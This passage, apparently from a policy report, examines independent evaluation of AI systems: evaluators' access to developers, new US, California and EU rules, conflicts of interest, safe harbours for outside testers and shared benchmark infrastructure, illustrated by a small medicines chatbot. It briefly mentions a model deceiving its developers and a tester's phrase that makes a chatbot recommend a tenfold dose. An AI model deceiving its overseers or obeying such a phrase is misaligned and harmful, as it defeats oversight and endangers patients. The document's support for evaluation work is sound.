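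They still fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal messages. She considers employees especially useful because they tell evaluators what they are missing.

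OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Some restrictions are sensible. A company should check who gets access to an unreleased model that is good at hacking, and a short pilot is a reasonable way to learn what goes wrong. But an evaluator who can speak freely only to approved employees will probably hear less about problems the company would rather not discuss.

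Apollo Research also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research establishes it independently. This protects readers against mistaken gossip. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research may tell readers so.

### What the new rules supply

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord, promising to monitor their systems' capabilities and behaviour and to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI presents its four contracts as support for this promise.

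California has passed two laws on outside assessment of AI systems. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, which assess AI systems for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

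An expert report that Governor Gavin Newsom released on 18 November would go much further. It proposes that California set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and use. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, licensed organisations would turn the standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings. This would remove the main weakness of the Transluce contract, because regulators would see what the company had kept out of the published report. The legislature still has to approve the proposals.

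The European Union already has stronger powers over general-purpose models. Article 92 of its AI Act lets the AI Office, part of the European Commission, evaluate a model if the developer's documents don't settle whether it complies, or to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole Union. The office can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. The Commission has had these enforcement powers since August 2026. However, the Act doesn't oblige developers to hire outside evaluators before every release.

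| Measure | Status | What it requires or allows | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pledge | Voluntary | Evaluators with employee-like access | People, for Anthropic's systems |
| OpenAI's pledge | Voluntary | Four organisations with selected access | Access, and computing for at least some of the work |
| White House accord | Voluntary | An outside auditor or evaluator for each of six companies | Demand for evaluators |
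| California's SB 813 | Law | A framework for verification organisations | A way to recognise qualified people |
| California's AB 1405 | Law | A registry of auditors and standards for them | A way to find auditors |
| California's expert report | Proposal | State standards and mandatory independent tests | Test procedures, and money for public computing |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Law | Official evaluation of a general-purpose model | Public evaluators, for selected cases |

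None of the measures already adopted appears to fund tests that other developers could reuse. Most increase demand for evaluators. If six large companies and several governments all hire from the same few dozen organisations, evaluators may have even less time for each system until more people learn the work.

Legal requirements could also encourage companies to do the minimum, according to Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. He adds that an assessor who is there only because the law requires it may find it harder to win support for deeper changes. These are good reasons to write the law carefully, but voluntary testing allows a company to do less than the minimum.

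### Who should pay

There is a reasonable case for making companies pay for their own evaluations. They create the risk, profit from the product, and have far more money than most nonprofits. The money would also help evaluators hire and keep specialists whom developers could otherwise recruit. Businesses already pay the auditors who check their accounts.

One objection to outside testing is that evaluators who want another contract have a reason to go easy on the developer. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had admitted to being careful because they wanted companies to let them back in. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares this to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could effectively shop for the rating they wanted.

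A company that shops around for evaluators can get a good result even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose the medicines chatbot fails on 0.6% of dosing questions, slightly above the company's limit of 0.5%. It has about a 3% chance of answering 600 questions without a dangerous mistake. If the company hires five firms, each with its own 600 questions, and publishes only the best report, the chance of at least one clean result is about 13%. To prevent this, the company could announce every evaluation before it starts.

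Refusing payment from AI companies removes only part of an evaluator's conflict of interest. METR takes no payment from them beyond free use of their products, but it has disclosed that this benefit and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. METR staff member Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. MINT Research reports that the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) refuses cash from frontier companies but accepts credits for using their models.

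Business and personal ties can matter as much as fees. Accenture also helps Anthropic sell its AI tools to other companies, and the two firms' announcements didn't address this. Goodfire's work at OpenAI is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz considers it closer to contract work than to an independent assessment. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British consultancy on the safety of technical systems, told NPR that anyone with enough expertise will probably have had contact with the companies. Banning all such ties would exclude most qualified people, so disclosure and waiting periods between jobs are more practical.

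Siegel-Singh proposes that companies and governments contribute to a common fund for paying evaluators, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. An evaluator would then not depend on the company under review for its fee, but would still depend on it for access, which is the pressure METR describes. A common fund works better if the law also guarantees access and someone other than the company chooses the evaluator.

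California's expert report suggests that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors, and that it have the power to revoke the licence of any auditor that isn't sufficiently independent or competent. It also proposes funding a public computing service, CalCompute, through a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors. State officials could be slow or choose badly, and the state would need its own experts to judge the auditors' work. But auditors wouldn't need to please a developer to win their next assignment, so having the state assign them seems the most direct answer to the conflict of interest.

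### Testers without a contract

Many people find faults in AI systems without being hired to. They risk losing their accounts, because testing whether a system gives dangerous answers can look just like trying to get them, and a company might also sue them for breaking its terms of use. Speakers at the workshop that Freedom to Tinker describes therefore called for safe harbours. A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow agreed rules, while a technical one protects their access from suspension.

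Software security has established ways of reporting faults and rewarding people who find them. Nicholas Carlini, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, said at the workshop that AI had no comparable norms and that it was often unclear whom to tell. Every product built on a model may share its faults. Suppose a visitor finds a phrase that makes the medicines chatbot recommend ten times the correct dose. If he tells only the medicines company, a rival that uses the same model may stay exposed, but if he publishes the phrase at once, somebody could misuse it before either company repairs its product.

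Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented a scheme for coordinating such reports, including a process for settling disputes about whether something is a flaw. The medicines company can adopt a simpler policy on its own. It could publish an address for reports, ask testers not to use other people's data, promise not to sue anyone who follows the rules, and say how soon it will reply. But it can't promise that its model's supplier won't suspend a tester's account, so it should get the supplier's agreement before inviting people to attack the chatbot.

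### What the medicines company can obtain

Most of these measures will do little for a company of 12 people. An evaluator inside OpenAI might discover that a model deceives its developers, but is very unlikely to check whether a chatbot gives the right ibuprofen warning in Spanish. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* promised voluntary testing for model builders of any size, developed with the US government's AI safety institute. But the medicines company doesn't build models, and the subjects the announcement mentions are mathematics, reasoning and coding.

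California's registry may be more useful, because AB 1405 covers auditors who check whether AI systems comply with state law, including systems that aren't frontier models. A registered auditor may not know anything about medicines, so the company would still have to find a pharmacist who speaks Spanish. The company could also ask universities and hospitals, which might accept a lower fee in return for permission to publish the results.

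The company could also hire a commercial testing firm like those in Singapore's pilot. At a hypothetical rate of $150 an hour, 50 to 100 hours of work would cost $7,500 to $15,000. That is several times the cost of the company's own chat test, but the company could probably afford it once a year.

The company is in a better position than a frontier developer in two ways. It can easily give an evaluator everything it controls, including its instructions to the model, the leaflets, the filters and a random sample of conversations with personal details removed. The usual conflict of interest is also weaker. If a testing firm has 50 clients that each pay $15,000 a year, losing one costs it 2% of its income, so it can deliver bad news without much financial risk. An evaluator of frontier models has a handful of possible clients and may never regain access if it upsets one.

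The company can't give the evaluator access to the model itself. It can ask the supplier for outsiders' reports and for notice of updates, but a customer of this size has little bargaining power. The contract with the evaluator should therefore name the exact version of the model under test and reserve some hours for a second round of testing. If the supplier replaces the model a month later, the evaluator can repeat the dosing questions on the new version before the company switches its patients over.

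## Which shared resources would close which gaps

For most of the gaps described so far, one organisation can supply what is the same for every developer, but each developer has to supply what depends on its product. The medicines company, for example, can use the same testing software as a bank or a government institute, but nobody outside the company knows how often its patients ask about doses.

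Two of the newest shared resources come from the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers at universities, companies and nonprofits. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) presents a common format and a public database for test results. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim et al., 2026) presents a website that combines those results with information about benchmarks and models, and shows what is missing.

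| Gap | What developers can share | What stays local | What exists and who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findability | A searchable register of tests and results | The judgement that a test fits the product | Evaluation Cards (EvalEval Coalition); the Inspect Evals register |
| Coverage | Lists of known dangers, starter questions | Patients' wording, the mix of questions, the tolerable failure rate | AILuminate, for general chatbots (MLCommons) |
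| Labels | Answers that several experts have labelled | Labels for a sample of the product's own answers | Datasets from the researchers behind *A Coin Flip for Safety* |
| Judges | Grading instructions, error rates, correction formulas | A check of the judge on the product's own answers | Correction code from Lee and colleagues |
| Software | Harnesses, statistical code | The connection to the product's documents and filters | Inspect (AISI) |
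| Isolation | Sandboxing tools, imitation websites | A copy of the systems the agent will use | The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit (AISI) |
| Usage data | Incident reports, anonymised conversations | Full logs, the share of risky conversations | The AI Incident Database (Responsible AI Collaborative); WildChat (Allen Institute for AI) |
| Upkeep | Version numbers, corrections, retirement notices | A new test run after each update of the product | Correction rules for Every Eval Ever (EvalEval Coalition) |

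Software and isolation are in the best condition, largely because a government institute employs people to work on them. Labels and upkeep depend mostly on research teams and volunteers, who may move on.

### Why good tests stay private or go out of date

Batzner and colleagues call evaluation infrastructure a public good, because everybody needs it but nobody gains enough from it to build it alone. Suppose 30 companies run chatbots about medicines and could share a bank of 3,000 test questions. If pharmacists need 15 minutes to write and check each question, at $80 an hour, the bank costs $60,000 to build, plus $20,000 a year to keep current. If it saves each company $8,000 a year, they save $240,000 a year in total, but no single company would spend $80,000 in the first year to save $8,000.

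The companies could split the first year's bill at about $2,700 each, though each would save more if the others paid. If fewer than ten pay, each one's share exceeds what it saves that year. From the second year on, three payers are enough. Upkeep is much easier to afford than construction in this example, so if upkeep is still neglected, the cause is probably the incentives of the people who would do it.

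Most of the benchmark builders Li and colleagues interviewed had not updated their benchmarks, because they saw too little incentive or too high a cost. Every Eval Ever offers co-authorship for significant contributions, which can include data and tools. This reward costs the project little, and academics value it, although being one of nearly 50 authors counts for less than having a paper of one's own. It would mean little to experts outside academia, such as pharmacists.

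Companies have other reasons to keep their tests private. The questions may come from customers' conversations, a published set may end up in training data, and a list of known failures could help someone who sues the company. Li and colleagues ask companies to publish at least a high-level description of their internal methods, such as in the documents that accompany a model. This would take little effort and reveal little to rivals. But nobody can rerun a test from such a description, so it would help the medicines company plan its work without saving it much labour.

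Commercial suppliers could fill part of the gap. In *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world*, Chowdhury and Kumar argue that good evaluation needs its own infrastructure, including scenarios written with users and experts and data from real use. Both have an interest in this argument, since Chowdhury founded a company in 2025 to build that infrastructure and Kumar leads a related nonprofit. The argument is still reasonable, but a firm that sells tests has the same reason as any other company to keep its best questions private.

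### Versions, expiry dates and retirement

A good register would let a developer check within a minute whether a benchmark is still current. Evaluation Cards has a field where builders can mark a benchmark as maintained, deprecated (no longer recommended) or superseded. Reuel and colleagues found that none of the 635 benchmarks had an entry in this field. The field is new and voluntary, and software can't fill it in, so the lack of entries may be weak evidence of builders' attitudes. But it does show that a register needs someone to maintain the entries.

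The other documentation also looks incomplete. The median benchmark scored 10.7% for completeness, or about three of 28 fields. However, the platform had matching descriptions for only 211 of the benchmarks, so the median benchmark probably has none, and the low score partly reflects gaps in the platform's own sources.

*Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) proposes criteria for deciding when to withdraw a benchmark, fully or in part. It warns that an outdated benchmark can make models look more capable than they are or hide what they can do. Li and colleagues suggest that a benchmark may need to be updated or retired if all models score near the maximum, the meaning of the concept it measures has changed, or real inputs have drifted away from the test items.

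Whether the first of these grounds applies depends on what the test is for. A set of questions that every medicines chatbot passes can no longer rank the chatbots, but it can still show that an update has broken the warning about warfarin. A register should therefore record the purpose for which a benchmark has expired, so that nobody discards a useful check because it no longer ranks the best systems.

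A single expiry date for the whole set is also too crude for medicines. Suppose guidance changes each year for 8% of the company's 600 dosing questions, or 48 questions. The company's limit of 0.5% allows three failures in 600, and three answers would be out of date after about 23 days. Replacing the whole set every month would be far too expensive. The company could instead tag each question with the drugs it concerns and the source of its answer, then recheck only the questions affected by a change. At five minutes per question, rechecking 48 would take a pharmacist four hours a year and cost $320. Watching for changes in the guidance is the larger job, and one shared service could do it for all 30 companies.

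### Common formats for results

A register is more useful if it also contains results that readers can compare. Each record in Every Eval Ever lists who ran a test, which model they used, how they accessed it, what settings they chose and what the score means. It can also include every question and answer. Converters translate logs from Inspect, HELM and EleutherAI's harness into this format, so a company that already uses one of these tools doesn't have to enter the data by hand.

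Such detail is needed because the same model can get different scores on different harnesses. For this reason, people have reported scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 for LLaMA 65B, an older Meta model, on MMLU, the large multiple-choice test. Every Eval Ever keeps both results, and readers can see the difference in the records.

By 4 May 2026, the database held more than 200,000 results on 2,273 benchmarks. Batzner and colleagues conservatively estimate that reproducing the runs would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. This is an upper limit on some of the savings, since few people would have repeated every run. Researchers have already used the data to study how benchmarks become saturated.

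Models' answers to individual questions may be the most valuable part. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM and compared their answers with the official ones. On one reasoning test, the official records for the Pythia model contained only empty answers, all scored zero. A reader who saw only the zero would have concluded that the model couldn't reason. OpenEval proposes a repository organised around single test items. If it grows large enough, a developer might search it for "warfarin" instead of guessing which benchmarks mention the drug.

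A common format can't recover information that nobody recorded, though. In 98% of the rows in Every Eval Ever, the service that ran the model is missing or marked as unknown. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the results in Evaluation Cards lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. They also found that, for 180 pairs of model and benchmark where both the developer and an outsider had reported results, the outsiders gave 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers gave none.

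In addition, 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark each had a result from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. The sample is small and the threshold does not account for chance, but these differences are still a good reason for the medicines company not to choose a model based on one published score.

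Evaluation Cards translates such gaps into plain sentences for readers without technical training, for example "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." People interviewed for the project liked it, and one said it saved a huge amount of time, but it has yet to be tested systematically with users. EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains how to show a score on a model's page with a link to the full record. This may help more than a separate website, because many developers already choose models on Hugging Face.

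In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) offer a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, with 28 criteria and a three-page template. Under this standard, a report should state, among other things, which threat a test concerns, how the testers graded it, how well people did on it, and what result would have changed the conclusion. They consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society.

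*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to reports on three leading models of 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report gave at least part of the required information. No report met any of the other seven, which included giving an example question and stating what result would overturn the conclusion.

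In one of their examples, OpenAI used a version of a virology test in which the model picks a single correct answer, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. On the harder version, where the model has to find all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Readers of OpenAI's report could easily have missed that o3 was better at troubleshooting virology experiments.

All three reports came out before STREAM, so they can't show whether the standard changes what companies publish, but they do provide a baseline. Repeating the comparison with reports from 2026 would take little more than a few weeks' work and would help funders decide whether to support more standards of this kind.

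SecureBio reports that it follows another standard, AEF-1, in every model assessment. This is evidence of adoption, although SecureBio helped write the standard. But an evaluator can achieve little by adopting a standard that the developer doesn't follow. For example, OpenAI gave SecureBio far less time to assess Astra than AEF-1 recommends.

### Hidden questions and their keepers

Public records help people compare results but can't stop developers from training on the questions, so some organisations keep part of a test secret. MLCommons does this for AILuminate, and NIST's new testing scheme also uses hidden data. A pharmacists' association could do the same with the bank of 3,000 medicine questions. If it draws 600 at random for each test and runs 40 tests a year, the $20,000 annual upkeep comes to $500 a test, excluding the cost of running the models and grading the answers.

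The chatbot companies would never see the questions, but the providers of their underlying models would, because every question the association sends to a chatbot also goes to the model provider. Each test exposes a fifth of the bank. After five tests of products that use the same provider, that provider has received about 67% of the questions (1 − 0.8⁵), and after ten it has received about 89%. The association would need providers to agree not to store the questions or train on them. It should also retire each question after a fixed number of uses, which would raise the cost of upkeep.

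Secrecy also makes it harder for a company that fails to fix its chatbot, because an engineer can't repair it if she learns only that it gave four dangerous answers. The association could describe the type of each failure, such as a missed interaction or a misread age, and let a neutral pharmacist review disputed verdicts. It could also publish a few sample questions. Reed and colleagues suggest this for private biology tests because even one example shows readers what kind of task the model faced and reveals very little of the test.

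A hidden question bank would let buyers compare chatbots more fairly. But the medicines company couldn't use it to learn how often its own chatbot fails, because the association's mix of questions will differ from what the company's patients ask.

### Turning failures into test questions

The company can learn about its own patients only from use. Other industries have turned reports of harm into better tests. Weidinger and colleagues describe how reports in a US database of faulty medical devices revealed failures that affected some racial groups. Health authorities then issued guidance on including those groups in trials before a device goes on sale.

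AI developers have also begun to draw on data from real use. Weidinger and colleagues mention Clio, Anthropic's system for analysing how people use Claude, and WildBench, a benchmark that the Allen Institute for AI built from real conversations. Outsiders rarely have such data. At a National Academies workshop in June 2024, recorded in *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University complained that chatbot evaluators have too little data on genuine interactions. He proposed arrangements that would let researchers study companies' logs while protecting users' privacy.

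The medicines chatbot may give 730 dangerous answers a year even if it meets its limit. If patients or pharmacists report 5% of them, the company gets about 36 reports. For each one, an employee removes the personal details, and a pharmacist works out what a safe answer would have contained. The company then adds the question to its hard set, not to the set of typical questions. At 20 minutes per report, the pharmacist's time costs about $960 a year.

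If all 30 companies had a similar number of reports and pooled them, each would see more than 1,000 a year. A company could then test for a failure before it affected its own patients, which is especially useful when two products rely on the same model. The companies may fear lawsuits or bad publicity, so a trusted body would have to remove their names from the reports. Even then, some would take reports and contribute none. Drug makers face the same temptation, so regulators require them to report side effects.

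Reports will also miss failures that nobody notices. If a chatbot tells a patient she can take ibuprofen with warfarin and she doesn't bleed, she has no reason to complain.

### Defined concepts or tests refined in use

Researchers disagree about how far evaluators should rely on such experience. Weidinger and colleagues want evaluators to start with the concept they mean to measure, break it into observable parts and choose a measure for each. Li and colleagues object that top-down methods adapt poorly to what people learn after release. They prefer what they call bricolage, in which evaluators may start from a rigorous theory but repeatedly revise the test in the setting where people use the product.

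The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Weidinger and colleagues also reject "one size fits all" evaluations, and they want evidence from use to correct earlier tests. They point out that European ideas of a car's "crashworthiness" grew to include the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. Li and colleagues want public benchmarks to continue alongside companies' internal tests.

A trade-off remains, because every change that tailors a test to one product makes its results harder to compare with those of another. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said at the workshop that measurements need to be consistent across organisations but also flexible enough for each context.

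The medicines chatbot needs both approaches. At the same workshop, Wallach described a method the company could use at the start. It involves listing what a system might do, breaking each event into components, and ranking the risks by undesirability multiplied by probability. For example, the company might give a tenfold dosing error a weight of 1 and a missing warning a weight of 0.1. If it expects a dosing error in one of 200,000 conversations and a missing warning in one of 10,000, the scores are 0.000005 and 0.00001. It should then work on missing warnings first, even though each one is less serious.

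The company will learn from its logs where its questions are too narrow. Many patients in Spain take acenocoumarol, which they know by the brand name Sintrom, instead of warfarin. Ibuprofen is dangerous with either drug. A definition that refers to "blood thinners" covers both, but an American pharmacist might write 50 questions about warfarin and none about Sintrom. The company would notice the omission in its logs as soon as a few patients used the name. It can also use the definition to look for missing warnings that no patient has reported.

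The company can therefore borrow Inspect to run the test, a judge with tested instructions, the formula that corrects for the judge's errors, and Wallach's method for ranking risks. It has to check the judge on the company's own answers. It also has to write at least some of the Spanish dosing questions itself, because they have to match its patients' wording and medicines. It has to set its own tolerable failure rate too, because that depends on how many conversations concern doses.

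Participants in the workshop held by Partnership on AI and MLCommons similarly wanted thorough tests from developers who train a model, further tests from those who adapt it, and continuous retesting from those who build it into products.

A common core of questions might satisfy both sides. Every medicines chatbot could answer the same 200, and each company would add several hundred of its own. The core would reveal large differences between products but not small ones, because the margin of error for a chatbot that passes 96% of 200 questions is about 2.7 percentage points either way.

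### Objections to sharing

Software, statistical methods and reporting formats can be shared because they don't lose their value when developers study them. Some critics think that sharing a test destroys it because developers will train on it, which is a good reason not to publish every question. Open Philanthropy advised its grant applicants to keep a representative part of the questions private and compare scores on the public and private parts, which can reveal contamination.

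Shared tests in biology and cybersecurity could also help attackers. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* found repositories that openly exposed harmful content, and only 6% of those examined included any ethical considerations. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave sensitive details out of public reports and give them to an independent body, such as a government institute, which then adds a statement to the report. Readers still have to trust that body's competence, but they no longer depend on the developer's word alone.

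A third worry is that a standard becomes a formality. Alex Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology gave the workshop an example from New York City, which requires audits of automated hiring tools for bias by race, ethnicity and sex. When advocates asked why the law left out disability, they were told that disability discrimination would be too hard to measure. An employer can therefore pass the audit with a tool that rejects disabled applicants.

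Companies can also cheat on a fixed test. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars. Their standard covers only how well a developer reports a test, so a bad test could meet every criterion. Evaluation Cards avoids grades and pass marks, which removes a target that companies might chase but leaves the buyer to decide what the evidence is worth. Regularly changing the questions and checking results against real incidents would offer better protection than either approach.

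Finally, a consortium may favor its own members. Staff of Meta and IBM are among the contributors to Every Eval Ever, and its core maintainers make the final decision when there is a dispute. Some of its rules limit this risk. Nobody can alter a record after the project has accepted it, and corrections and retractions go through an explicit process, so a member can't quietly replace an embarrassing score. Reuel and colleagues have also released the code for Evaluation Cards, so dissatisfied users can run their own version.

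These protections don't work for a hidden test, because outsiders can't copy questions they aren't allowed to see. The pharmacists' association would need stricter rules. It could publish its sources of income, give most seats on its board to people who don't work for chatbot companies, and let an outside pharmacist inspect a random sample of the questions each year.

### Public and philanthropic money

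Governments have paid for some of the shared work. In March 2024, the US Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million on its AI safety institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2024, the UK government announced £8.5 million in grants for research on the wider risks of AI to society, led by its own institute, now AISI. In 2025, the European Commission sought bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety for the AI Office. These sums date from the programmes' early years, so they show the rough scale of funding rather than current budgets. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also provides guidance that its members can share.

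Foundations tend to pay for new tests. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) invited proposals until 1 April 2025 for work on measuring AI capabilities, and expected to give between $200,000 and $5 million per project over six months to two years. An earlier call, in November 2023, produced LAB-Bench, a set of biology tasks, and Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. The UK and US institutes included both in their pre-release tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

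This is better evidence of use than most benchmarks have, but it also shows how quickly a grant-funded benchmark can become too easy. By the time of the second call, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had matched or beaten people in two of the five LAB-Bench categories that the foundation cited. A two-year grant may therefore end just as the benchmark needs harder questions.

Upkeep costs much less than this. Inspect Evals asked for $50,000 to cover three months. At that rate, a year would cost $200,000, the same as the smallest grant in Open Philanthropy's range. A foundation that gives $1 million for a new benchmark could hold back $200,000 and pay $50,000 a year for four years of corrections. It could release each payment only after the builder has updated the benchmark's entry in a public register. Builders would then have a reason to fill in the field that is empty for all 635 benchmarks in Evaluation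 Cards.

Some expensive studies are also worth paying for once. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University told the National Academies workshop that what people learn from an assessment often depends on how much they invest in it. Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind suggested looking for cheaper substitutes so that evaluators can use several methods. A funder could pay for a study in which 500 patients read chatbots' answers in English and Spanish and explain what they would do next. Researchers could then check which automatic scores predict whether patients understood the warning. The medicines company could not afford such a study, but it could use a score that the study had validated.
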